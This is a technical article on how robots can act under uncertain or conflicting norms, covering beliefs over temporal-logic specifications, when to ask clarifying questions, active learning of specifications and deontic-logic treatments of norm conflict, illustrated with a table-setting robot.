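| Expected satisfaction | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

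### Caution and freedom

There are 8!/3! = 6,720 ways to place the eight pieces with the large plate, small plate and bowl in the right order. A robot that chose among them at random would use about 6,400 of them in 20,000 runs. The robot that tried to satisfy all 25 candidates used fewer than 2,000, because it also obeyed ordering rules that nobody had intended. Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and "creativity". They also consider computation, since every extra formula enlarges the automaton.

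Having several acceptable orders for placing the pieces helps a household mainly because it gives the robot more options when something goes wrong. In one test on the real arm, a piece was hidden from view, and the robot placed all the others before waiting for it to reappear. If the robot had believed that the hidden piece must come first, it would have had to wait from the start.

The simulation suggests that considering a few formulas instead of one is enough to prevent most violations. Going from one formula to three cut the violations from about half of all runs to 13 in 20,000. Increasing the number to 25 prevented only ten more, and the number of distinct orders fell by 60%. The few remaining violations may have little to do with the formulas, because the policies chose actions partly at random, favouring those with higher estimates, and so could occasionally make a bad move. The table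 also has only one result per criterion, so it doesn't show how much the numbers would vary if Shah and colleagues trained the agents again.

The robot with δ = 0.3 kept only the three most probable formulas, so it discarded the true one, which ranked fourth. It still followed the true specification in 99.9% of runs, presumably because the three formulas together required the correct order. If the candidate formulas had conflicted, dropping the true one could have led the robot to violate the specification.

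The "most likely" row has 10,215 distinct orders, but only 6,720 orders are valid, so at least 3,495 of them were wrong and the extra variety is partly mistakes. The tests on the real arm add little to the comparison of the other three criteria, which each produced 20 different orders and no violations in 20 runs. A robot that broke the specification in 10% of runs would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a violation.

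### When a fixed belief is enough

The probabilities in the belief affect only the final rewards and stay the same while the robot acts. Keeping them fixed does not make the plan worse if nothing the robot observes during the task gives evidence about what people meant.

Suppose candidate *i* has probability *Pᵢ* and would give the reward *Rᵢ*. Without evidence about the formula, the robot has to follow the same policy whichever candidate is the right one. The policy's expected reward is therefore the average of what it would earn under each candidate, weighted by *Pᵢ*. Since expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, the robot gets the same number by averaging the rewards first:

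Σ *Pᵢ* × (expected total of *Rᵢ*) = expected total of Σ *Pᵢ* *Rᵢ*

The best policy for the average reward is thus the best policy overall. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for uncertain rewards that depend on the current state, and the automaton turns LTL formulas into rewards of that kind. The result supports expected satisfaction in particular, because that criterion averages the candidates' rewards in this way.

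The robot still observes many things during the task, such as a plate slipping from its gripper. But the plate is equally likely to slip whichever formula the household meant, so by Bayes' theorem the belief doesn't change.

If evidence arrives only between tasks, the robot can update its belief and plan again. In *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (Shah, 2021), the robot updates its belief after each demonstration or assessment from a teacher. As long as the list of candidate formulas stays the same, the automaton for expected satisfaction also stays the same, and only the final rewards change. If the probability of the plate-first formula rose from 0.3 to 0.6, putting the bowl down first would earn −0.2 (0.4 − 0.6) instead of 0.4.

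### When the formula is a hidden part of the state

If evidence arrives during the task, however, the robot may do better by preparing for it. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe a small world with two rooms whose doors lock once the agent enters. One room has a blue and a red square, and the other has a blue and a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent that knows its formula can always succeed, while one that doesn't has to guess which room to enter and succeeds half the time.

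Now suppose that after three steps a person will call out the right colour, and that the robot hears it correctly 80% of the time. A robot that plans as though its current belief were final has no reason to wait, so it picks a room and succeeds with probability 0.5. Updating its belief when the call comes doesn't help, because the door has locked by then. A robot that plans for the call waits outside and succeeds with probability 0.8. Even if rewards are discounted by 5% per step, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.69 of an immediate success, compared with 0.5 for going in at once.

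To plan this way, the robot has to treat the intended formula as a hidden part of the state. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines such a model, called a hidden-goal MDP. A person chooses a goal at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. The assistant can't see the goal but sees everything else, including the person's actions. In effect, it is acting in one of several MDPs with the same states, without knowing which. A good policy has to depend on the history, because earlier actions can reveal the goal.

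For a belief over formulas, the state would have three parts: the physical situation, what remains to be satisfied in each candidate formula, and which candidate the household meant. Only the last is hidden from the robot. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' theorem after each thing the person does, and it plans over beliefs as well as situations. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) does this for robots that assist a user with an unknown goal, and assigns a value to each belief. But a belief over 25 formulas has 24 independent, continuous probabilities, so the robot can't list every possible belief as it lists the states of an automaton.

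Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether a policy can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has only one possible outcome. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for it. However, the proof uses cases in which the person's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it's too late to help, while the actions of people in a kitchen usually reveal something earlier.

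The problem is much easier in some special cases, such as when help can never do harm and people always use it when it serves their goal. Fern and colleagues showed that, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, the average loss from using a simple short-sighted rule is then at most the entropy of the belief, a measure of its uncertainty. For 25 candidates, the entropy is at most log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6, so the assistant would miss fewer than five chances to help on average, however long the task. This bound doesn't cover a robot that may break a norm, because putting the bowl down too early does harm.

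Other systems avoid planning over future beliefs by updating and replanning often. *NOPA* (2023), a method for home assistants, estimates a person's goal from their past actions, makes a plan to help, carries out the plan's first action, and then repeats. This works well if mistakes are easy to undo, but it would not make the robot wait outside the locking doors.

All these methods need a model of how people would behave under each candidate. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) studies a person and a robot who build something together, each with a private view of the target. The robot learns from the person's moves and messages by using a model of what someone with a given target would do or write. If such a model is wrong, updating with it can leave the robot worse off than keeping its belief fixed. Suppose a robot puts the bowl down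 first and assumes that a household with a plate-first rule would object 90% of the time, while a household without one never would. If nobody objects, the probability of the rule falls from 0.3 to 0.03/0.73 ≈ 0.04, and after a second evening without objections it is below 0.005. If the family has the rule but is too polite to complain, the robot becomes almost certain of the wrong formula.

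## Deciding when to ask which formula is meant

If a robot can't tell from a polite family's silence whether the plate has to go down first, it could ask. But questions take up people's time, and some answers would make no difference to what the robot does. Decision theorists compare the two by calculating the value of information, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this calculation to AI agents that have received an unclear request. For a robot with a belief over formulas, it has three steps:

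1. Find the best score the robot can expect if it acts now.
2. For each possible answer, update the belief and find the best score the robot could then expect. Average these scores, weighted by the probability of each answer.
3. Subtract the first result from the second.

The difference is the value of the question. The robot asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

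### What an answer is worth

Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the household wants the bowl on the table and 20% sure that it wants the bowl kept off. No trace satisfies both formulas. If the robot acts now, it puts out the bowl and has a 0.8 chance of satisfying the intended formula. If it asks first and the answer is certain to be correct, that chance rises to 1. Expected satisfaction is twice the chance of success minus 1, so it rises from 0.6 to 1, and the question is worth 0.4.

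Now suppose the plate-first formula has probability 0.3 and the bowl formula 0.7. Putting the plate down first satisfies both, so when the plates are clean, the robot is certain to succeed and an answer can't improve its score. An answer helps when following the order is inconvenient, because the robot may learn that it doesn't have to. If the plates are in the dishwasher, for example, waiting for one might lower the score by 0.2. A robot that doesn't ask should wait, for a score of 0.8. A robot that asks waits only if the plate-first formula is the intended one, so its average score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94, an improvement of 0.14.

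Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove that a free answer never lowers the reward an agent can expect, provided that asking doesn't change the available actions or their rewards. This is because the agent can still do what it would have done without the answer. If no answer would change its action, the question is worth nothing. For example, in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent can give up some reward to learn the reward of a state, but it shouldn't if it has to pass through that state anyway.

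An answer can give the agent permission as well as information. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore counts a change in what the agent may do separately from a change in what it believes. For example, a robot might be almost certain that the family would let it use the good glasses but still need someone to give it permission.

### Asking by setting the table

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) presents a robot that queries its teacher by performing the task, after which the teacher accepts or rejects the result. The robot uses uncertainty sampling, which means it chooses the execution whose acceptability is most uncertain.

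A trace that the teacher is as likely to accept as to reject has an expected satisfaction of 0, so the robot looks for the final state whose reward is closest to 0 in the reward machine it already uses for planning. It then changes the rewards to 1 for the chosen state, 0 for the states on any path to it, and −1 for all others. Q-learning finds a policy that reaches the chosen state.

In the kitchen example with the candle, the final rewards were 1 for placing the plate and then the bowl, 0.4 for placing the bowl first, and −1 for going near the candle. The reward closest to 0 is 0.4, so the robot puts the bowl down first and keeps away from the candle. The other two outcomes have the same status under both formulas, so the teacher's verdict on them wouldn't help the robot learn which formula is meant.

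If the teacher accepts the execution, it counts as a counterexample to the plate-first formula. If this counterexample divides the formula's odds by 16, as in the earlier example, its probability falls from 0.3 to about 0.03. If the teacher rejects the execution, the bowl formula, which allows it, loses nearly all its probability.

This kind of query can also show that an apparent rule, such as putting the fork down before the spoon, is only a habit. The robot can try the opposite order itself, and if that order is accepted even once, this is strong evidence against the rule.

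### Five executions to learn a task

Shah and colleagues tested the method in simulations with up to five places to visit and five threats. In each run, the robot first received two demonstrations of a randomly chosen specification. It then learned from one to six further executions, in one of three ways:

- Active: it performed the most uncertain execution and received a verdict.
- Random: it chose its actions at random and received a verdict.
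- Batch: it received more demonstrations.

There were 200 runs for each number of further executions. The active robot's belief came closest to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of executions. The batch robot ended up about as confident as the active one, but was more often confident in the wrong formulas. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, near-identical demonstrations led the batch robot to adopt rules that were too strict.

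They then asked people to teach a real robot arm to set a table with five pieces. Fifteen people completed the study in person, and three others had their sessions cut short by a hardware failure. Twelve more took part remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person gave two demonstrations, judged three queries and then watched three test runs. In the first task, the robot had to place all five pieces, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. In the second, it had to place the dinner plate and then the bowl, and leave out the small plate. It could also add a knife and fork.

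| Task | Participants | True formula ranked first | Top formula wrong by one clause | Median similarity to the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five pieces | 21 | 14 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Optional and forbidden pieces | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.78 |

The paper's introduction gives an average similarity of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92), but its results section gives a median of 0.83 (interval 0.73 to 0.94). The robot made no mistakes in any test run.

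That record is weak evidence that the robot had learned which rules were unnecessary, since it could set the table correctly while obeying several of them. The user study also had no comparison group, so the evidence that queries work better than extra demonstrations comes from the simulations.

In later work, Shah let the robot choose whether to request a demonstration or a verdict. The robot could then learn the true specification even from a teacher who didn't select informative demonstrations.

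### Uncertain is not the same as useful

Uncertainty sampling can choose a question whose answer is useless. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the household wants the soup bowl rather than the salad bowl. Independently, it thinks there is a 50% chance that the plate must go down before whichever bowl it uses. Without asking, it would put down the plate and then the soup bowl, with an 80% chance of success.

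| Execution to ask about | Chance that it is acceptable | Chance of success after the verdict | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then soup bowl | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Soup bowl, then plate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plate, then salad bowl | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Salad bowl, then plate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Shah and colleagues' robot would choose the second row, because 0.4 is closest to 0.5. If the teacher accepts, the robot learns that the soup bowl is right and the order doesn't matter. If the teacher rejects, the soup bowl is still more likely than the salad bowl, with a probability of two thirds. In both cases, putting down the plate and then the soup bowl remains a best choice, so the verdict doesn't improve what the robot does. Asking about the plate and then the soup bowl would settle which bowl the household wants, and the robot would have put them down in that order anyway.

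Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches in experiments with language models. Their method, REVOIR, has a model list what the user might mean and simulate answers to possible questions, then estimates how much each answer would improve the result. A variant chose questions to reduce uncertainty instead. On ambiguous factual questions, with a small Llama model, REVOIR scored 0.537 out of 1 after asking about two questions per conversation, while the variant scored 0.536 after asking about nine. REVOIR's best score was 0.553, so quality differed little, but many of the variant's questions didn't help.

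REVOIR also did well at planning household cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as serving drinks first. It satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. When it had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59%. Language models simulated the users in both experiments, so neither tested whether people would tire of answering.

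The value of asking also depends on the stakes, which a measure of uncertainty leaves out. In one experiment by Dong and colleagues, an agent earned 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease, so the same uncertainty justified more questions about the disease than about the animal. An agent that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence can't account for this unless someone adjusts the level for each task. The value-based agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

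### Wrong answers and interruptions

Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher's verdicts are always right, but a tired parent may accept a table setting without looking closely. Suppose again that the robot is 80% sure the household wants the bowl on the table. If people answer correctly 90% of the time, the robot should follow their answer, which raises its chance of success from 80% to 90%. If they are right only 75% of the time, the robot should put the bowl on the table even after a "no", so asking once doesn't improve its chance of success.

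Two such questions can still be worth asking. If two family members make mistakes independently and both say "no", the bowl is more likely to be unwanted. The robot should then leave it off, and this policy raises its chance of success to about 0.86. A robot that considers only one question at a time would never discover this, because the first question appears worthless on its own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR has this limitation.

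The burden of an interruption is harder to estimate than the value of an answer. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set a word limit and apply no penalty to messages below it. Neither rule distinguishes a question asked on a quiet afternoon from one asked while a pot of soup is boiling over.

A calculation for a single dinner also undervalues answers that the robot can reuse. If a question about plates inconveniences the household by 1 unit and the answer saves 0.14 units each time the plates are in the dishwasher, asking isn't worthwhile for tonight alone. By the eighth such evening, though, the total saving exceeds the inconvenience. The answer to a question about tonight's seating plan has no such future benefit.

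Sometimes the robot can act and let people correct it. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with the small Llama model needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. Acting first suits mistakes that are easy to undo, such as a misplaced bowl, but not those that could cause an allergic reaction.

### Asking about an act without doing it

Uncertainty sampling selects acts that have about an even chance of being unacceptable. If a robot thought there was a 50% chance that the household banned peanuts, it might choose to serve peanut sauce as its query. The verdict might be very informative, but the child with the allergy would already have eaten the sauce. The robot therefore has to weigh the expected harm of the act against the information it would gain. It could also describe the act or show a simulation of it instead of performing it.

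*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a method in which the learner asks a teacher about traces without performing them. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. It picks one as its hypothesis and another as a rival, then searches for a trace that satisfies only one of the two. The teacher labels this trace as acceptable or not, which rules out at least one formula. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent and the learner drops the rival without asking.

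This could separate two rules that the table-setting robot can't distinguish by watching ordinary dinners: "plate first" and "never a bowl on the bare table". The robot could ask, "If a guest took the plate away, could I still put down the bowl?" without waiting for that to happen. Roy and Huang can also restrict questions to traces that are possible in a model of the environment. If that model had no guests, the two rules would be treated as equivalent and the robot would never ask.

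In tests on 36 formulas with a simulated teacher who made no mistakes, a learner that compared its hypothesis with all rivals always found a formula equivalent to the true one, at least on the traces it could ask about. After ten initial labels, it needed about six more on average when any trace was allowed, and two or three more when it was limited to a particular environment. But the formulas had at most three propositions. Searching slightly larger formulas took over a minute and 3.4 gigabytes of memory, so the dinner-table specification, with its 12 clauses, would be far too large for the method.

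The teacher could also give hints, such as "something is missing" or "these events are in the wrong order". The learner could use a hint to decide which rival formulas to consider first, or to exclude formulas that didn't match it. Excluding formulas reduced the number of questions by up to 16% when the hints were right, but when they were wrong, the learner found the true formula in only 54% to 74% of runs. Wrong hints didn't cause this drop when they affected only the order in which the learner considered formulas. A robot that assigns probabilities to formulas should therefore let a hint lower a formula's probability, but not to zero.

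### Asking before translating

A robot given an instruction in words can ask about it before committing to any formula. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) describes an early system that asked, for example, how many seconds the robot had to complete a task. A simple program that always answered correctly stood in for the user.

*ClarifySTL* presents a more elaborate system, which translates technical requirements into signal temporal logic. The system first checks whether a requirement is vague, meaning that it lacks a time, a number or a condition. If so, it asks for the missing detail, rewrites the requirement and checks again. It then looks for ambiguity. If it finds any, it generates several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and asks about where they differ. Once it finds no more problems, it produces the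 final formula.

Ten people with at least three years' experience with signal temporal logic answered the questions. The table compares the system with KGST, the strongest earlier translator, which can't ask questions. "Matching symbols" is the share of the reference formula's symbols that appear in the same position in the translation. "Matching verdicts" is the share of test signals on which both formulas give the same verdict.

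| Benchmark | Measure | KGST | ClarifySTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSTL | Matching symbols | 52.8% | 67.1% |
| DeepSTL | Matching verdicts | 70.3% | 82.7% |
| STL-DivEn | Matching symbols | 57.2% | 70.7% |
| STL-DivEn | Matching verdicts | 73.6% | 84.9% |

Asking questions didn't always help. The study also tested five general-purpose language models that asked questions without the specialised detectors. Compared with translating directly, all five matched more symbols on DeepSTL but fewer on STL-DivEn. General-purpose models were poor at spotting unclear requirements, and they wrote worse questions without the system's prompts.

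Asking a good question doesn't prevent a later mistake in translation. In the system's own worked example, a second signal has to decrease for 30 seconds after a first signal exceeds 0.2. The system asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user replies that they begin when the first signal first exceeds 0.2. But the final formula is F[10,150](*x*₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](*x*₂ < 0.5), which wrongly starts the 30 seconds at time 0.

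The system needed 3.7 rounds of clarification per requirement on DeepSTL. An engineer might accept that for a safety requirement, but few people would accept it each time they asked a robot for a bowl of soup. Many of the questions might be unnecessary for a robot, because the system asks about any ambiguity it detects, even when the answer would not change what the robot does. With the candle instruction, for example, it might ask how long the robot has to keep away, although the robot can satisfy every reading without knowing. Since the system already generates several candidate formulas, a planner could first look for a convenient plan that satisfies them all, and ask only if it finds none.

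## Norms that conflict, as distinct from norms that are uncertain

A norm conflict is a situation in which two norms both apply and the agent can't obey both. It can happen even when the agent is certain which norms it has. Suppose a robot asks a family which of two norms it has, and the family answers "both". One norm requires a clean hall before guests arrive, and the other forbids noise while the baby sleeps. The robot can obey both on most days, but not when guests are due in ten minutes and the baby is asleep.

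The family's norms don't contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reports a test from the philosopher Ruth Marcus, who counts a set of rules as consistent if people could always obey all of them in some possible world. The family's norms pass because the baby might never sleep when guests are due, but that doesn't tell the robot what to do today, when it can't obey them all.

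### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, counts something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, roughly a world where everyone does what they should. If the robot ought to vacuum now and also ought not to, then in every ideal world it both vacuums and doesn't. The logic excludes this with an axiom that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. The philosopher Lou Goble objects in *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) that the standard logic makes conflicts impossible even though they seem common.

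Removing the axiom is not enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains, the remaining rules still produce a "deontic explosion", in which a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, derives the explosion from two ordinary inferences:

- Whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory. If drivers ought to stay under 50 miles per hour, they ought to stay under 100.
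- If at least one of two things is obligatory, and the first is forbidden, the second is obligatory. Smith's country requires him to fight or do other public service, and his religion forbids fighting, so he ought to do the other service.

Applied to the vacuuming, they give:

1. The robot ought to vacuum.
2. The robot ought not to vacuum.
3. From 1, the robot ought to vacuum or smash the plates.
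4. From 2 and 3, the robot ought to smash the plates.

Nair shows that a logic with both inferences cannot avoid this result if new premises never cancel old conclusions and conclusions can serve as premises. Some logicians therefore give up the first inference, known as inheritance. It has other odd results. For example, it implies that someone who ought to mail a letter ought to mail it or burn it. But inheritance also helps find conflicts, and *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) relies on it to do so. If vacuuming always makes noise, for example, a duty to vacuum is also a duty to make noise, which conflicts with the ban on noise.

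Even carefully designed systems of deontic logic can show a mild form of deontic explosion, deriving obligations that they shouldn't. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) examines a system that Carmo and Jones proposed in 2022. If a student ideally ought to get an A but can't, the system makes it obligatory to get a C.

An agent with LTL norms has a similar problem. If it joins all its norms with "and" and no trace satisfies the result, every policy has zero probability of success, so the agent has no basis for choosing another policy over one that smashes the plates.

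### Suspending a norm at a cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by letting the agent suspend a norm for a while. Each norm still has a formula and an automaton, and the method adds the following:

1. The designer gives each norm a weight, which is a positive number that represents its importance.
2. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as though the step had not happened, and the agent incurs a cost equal to the weight.
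3. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, among those that satisfy every norm once the suspended steps are left out.

Later costs count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is:

violation cost = Σ γᵗ × (the weights of all norms suspended at step *t*)

A room that is dirty for three steps incurs a penalty of a little under three times the weight of G *roomsClean*, and then the norm applies again. As events unfold, the agent also reconsiders which past steps to treat as suspended, so an unlucky outcome doesn't commit it to a bad interpretation of its own history.

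In the vacuum-cleaning simulation, the weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for preventing injuries to people. The discount factor was 0.99. When cleaning was the only norm, the robot suspended it now and then to recharge, because a flat battery would have meant suspending it forever. The other three scenarios involved conflicts:

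| Scenario | Option | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle | wait for it to evaporate | 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701 |
| Puddle | vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass | leave it for one step | 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 |
| Broken glass | vacuum it | 200 |
| Glass and phone call | warn the person, leave the glass | 0.8 × 0.99 × 5 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |
| Glass and phone call | vacuum it | 200 |

The puddle would damage the robot but disappears in three steps, so the robot waits and meanwhile cleans up any mess in the other room. The glass stays until someone removes it, and at each step there is a 0.125 chance that the person walks in and gets hurt. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass, despite the damage to itself.

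In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who will then step around the glass. Reaching the person takes one step, and there is an 80% chance that the phone call is still going on. The robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor. The interruption adds only 3.96 to the cost, and never cleaning that room again adds the other 100.

### What the weights and the discount decide

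That last choice depends on the discount factor. If γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the room dirty forever would count for 200 instead of 100. The total for warning the person would then be 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead, even though the situation and the norms are the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable. With their settings, an injury that is certain to happen 528 steps from now counts for slightly less than damage to the robot today. They mention the alternative of minimising the average cost per step over an endless future, but then a temporary violation wouldn't matter at all.

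The designer has to fix the weights in advance, and they determine how the robot trades off violations of one norm against violations of another. Since 200 is 0.5% of 40,000, the robot will accept up to a 0.5% chance of injuring someone to avoid damage to itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz first describe a strict ranking, with weights used only among norms of equal rank, but their algorithm uses weights alone. A strict ranking would also have a drawback, because the tiniest risk of injury would outweigh any amount of damage or dirt.

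The penalty also depends on how the designer words the propositions, because the agent incurs the norm's weight at every step of a violation. With γ = 0.99, breaking a vase incurs 100 times the weight in total if the norm forbids the state "the vase is broken", but incurs the weight only once if the norm forbids the event "the robot breaks a vase".

Computation also limits the method, because *n* norms can be kept or suspended in 2ⁿ ways at each step, which is 16 for four norms and about a million for twenty. The planner also needs the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method only in these four small scenarios, which show that it can produce sensible choices, but not that people would agree with the weights.

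### Multiplying importance by probability

Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot is certain of its norms. A simple way to add uncertainty would be to multiply each norm's weight by the probability that the norm is real. Suppose norm A is certain and has a weight of 100, while norm B has a weight of 200 and a 50% chance of being real. Violating either one then has an expected weight of 100. If the robot has to break one of them once, will learn nothing beforehand and is judged only on the average weight of its violations, this method loses nothing, and the robot can break either.

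Now suppose the robot can ask whether B is real, for a penalty of 10. If B is real, the robot breaks A, for a penalty of 100. If not, it breaks B, for no penalty. The average total penalty is 50 + 10 = 60, so asking is better than acting at once. But if B were a certain norm with a weight of 100, asking would be worthless. A planner that receives only the two products, 100 and 100, can't distinguish these situations.

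Risk matters too, especially if the conflict comes up repeatedly. Breaking A on ten evenings does harm worth 1,000 (without discounting), while breaking B does harm worth either 0 or 2,000, because B is either real on all ten evenings or on none. A family that could tolerate a loss of 1,000 but not 2,000 would want the robot to break A. Physical risks often vary more from one evening to the next. If breaking B had an independent 50% chance each evening of doing harm worth 200, the total would be between 600 and 1,400 about nine times in ten.

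### Rivals and companions

Multiplication also hides whether the norms exclude each other. At most one of two rival readings is right, whereas two conflicting norms are both in force. In the table, the robot can break one norm or both:

| Situation | Cost of breaking the first only | Cost of breaking both |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain norms, weight 100 each | 100 | 200 |
| Two rival readings of one norm, weight 200, 50% each | 0 or 200 | 200 |
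| Two unrelated norms, weight 200, 50% each | 0 or 200 | 0, 200 or 400 |

The averages are 100 and 200 in every row. But if the norms are competing interpretations of what was intended, a robot that follows one of them may have done nothing wrong. If two norms both certainly apply and the robot can obey only one, it will break the other.

When a robot is unsure which of two readings of a norm a family intends, it should drop one if the family confirms the other. But when two norms conflict, such as keeping quiet and keeping the hall clean, the family's confirming that it cares about noise is no reason to doubt that it also wants a clean hall. A robot that treated the two norms as rival candidates, with probabilities that add up to 1, would wrongly conclude from the answer about noise that the family doesn't mind a dirty hall.

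A belief can represent both uncertainty and conflict if each candidate is a whole list of weighted norms. For instance, the robot might give a probability of 0.9 to "clean hall and no noise" and 0.1 to "clean hall" alone. Only one list is the intended one, so evidence can shift probability from one to another. The norms within a list all apply, and when they conflict, Kasenberg and Scheutz's method can determine which to suspend.

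Two lists could also contain the same norms with different weights. The robot would then know the family's norms but not which takes priority. Philosophers call this an epistemic conflict, according to the encyclopedia's article on moral dilemmas, and they agree that such conflicts occur. They disagree about whether there are also conflicts in which neither requirement takes priority. If there are, the robot could not find out which norm takes priority in those conflicts by asking more questions.

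Conflict and uncertainty can also differ in what the robot should do afterwards. The philosopher W.D. Ross held that someone who rightly breaks a minor promise so that they can help a person in need should still make it up to the person they let down. A robot that vacuums while the baby is asleep might therefore owe the parents an apology, even if vacuuming was the right choice. If it had only suspected a norm against noise and no such norm existed, it would have much less to apologise for.

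### Priority by source, date or scope

People often settle conflicts between norms without weights, by asking who made a rule, when, or how specific it is. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020), a master's dissertation that appeared online in 2025, builds such policies into an algorithm. The algorithm treats norms as arguments that attack each other, and draws them as points on a graph with a line between any two that conflict. It then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, which means that all norms of one colour are compatible. It scores each colour by how often its norms take priority over the norms they conflict with, and keeps the norms in the highest-scoring colour.

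In a more advanced version, the other norms still apply in a restricted form, which Joyce calls curtailment. Suppose one norm requires an agent to work from 9:00 to 17:00 and another requires a lunch break from 12:00 to 13:00. If lunch takes priority, the first norm becomes "work from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 13:00 to 17:00". If work takes priority, the lunch norm has no effect. Unlike a numerical weight such as 5, the result records the exception and the reason for it, for example that the lunch norm is more specific, so a person can read and dispute the rule.

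The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of norms, as long as the colouring is no slower. That is far better than exponential growth, but the algorithm only edits a list of norms and doesn't plan actions. Joyce tested it on randomly generated conflicts among 16 norms, mainly by counting how many norms it kept, so the tests barely measure whether it keeps the right ones.

The algorithm can drop the most important norm. Suppose there are three separate conflicts, each between a stronger and a weaker norm. The sensible answer is to keep the three stronger norms. But the colouring ignores priority, so it may give the most important norm the same colour as the weaker norms from the other two conflicts. That colour then has the stronger norm in only one conflict, while the other colour has it in two, so the algorithm keeps the other colour. The graph also shows only conflicts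 between pairs of norms. If a robot has enough battery for any two of three chores but not all three, no two chores conflict, so the algorithm keeps all three. Two of the published formulas also appear to be backwards, since they favour the older norm and the more general one.

### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) prevents the explosion by letting obligations and prohibitions apply only to single items, such as "vacuum", and never to combinations, such as "vacuum or smash the plates". Step 3 of the derivation is therefore not a formula in this logic. The same act can be both obligatory and forbidden, and nothing else follows from the conflict.

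The logic is "doxastic", meaning that it also describes beliefs. In their main example, a self-driving car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but must not do so if there is a cyclist on its right. They distinguish two versions of the prohibition:

- Don't move right if you believe that there is a cyclist.
- Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

If the car has no idea whether a cyclist is there, only the second version forbids it to move. A car that moves anyway violates this norm even if the lane turns out to be empty. Multiplying weight by probability can't express such a norm, because the penalty would then depend on whether a cyclist was really there. A household might similarly want a robot not to serve guests peanuts unless it can rule out an allergy. A robot that served them without asking would be at fault even if nobody fell ill.

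The logic can also distinguish a norm from the agent's belief that it applies. A car may be forbidden to move right but not believe that it is, perhaps because it has never learned the rule.

Engesser and Ciabattoni still use weights to choose between norms, but they judge each decision by its worst case. Suppose a car has a duty to make way for an ambulance, with a weight of 1, and is prohibited from moving right if a cyclist is there, with a weight of 2. Staying put carries a penalty of 1. Moving right carries a penalty of 2 if there is a cyclist and 0 if not, so a car that doesn't know stays put. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the possibilities need not be equally likely. That is a good reason not to assume equal probabilities, but it doesn't justify ignoring probabilities that the car does have. If the chance of a cyclist were 10%, moving right would have an expected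 penalty of only 0.2, but the worst-case rule would still keep the car in the ambulance's way.

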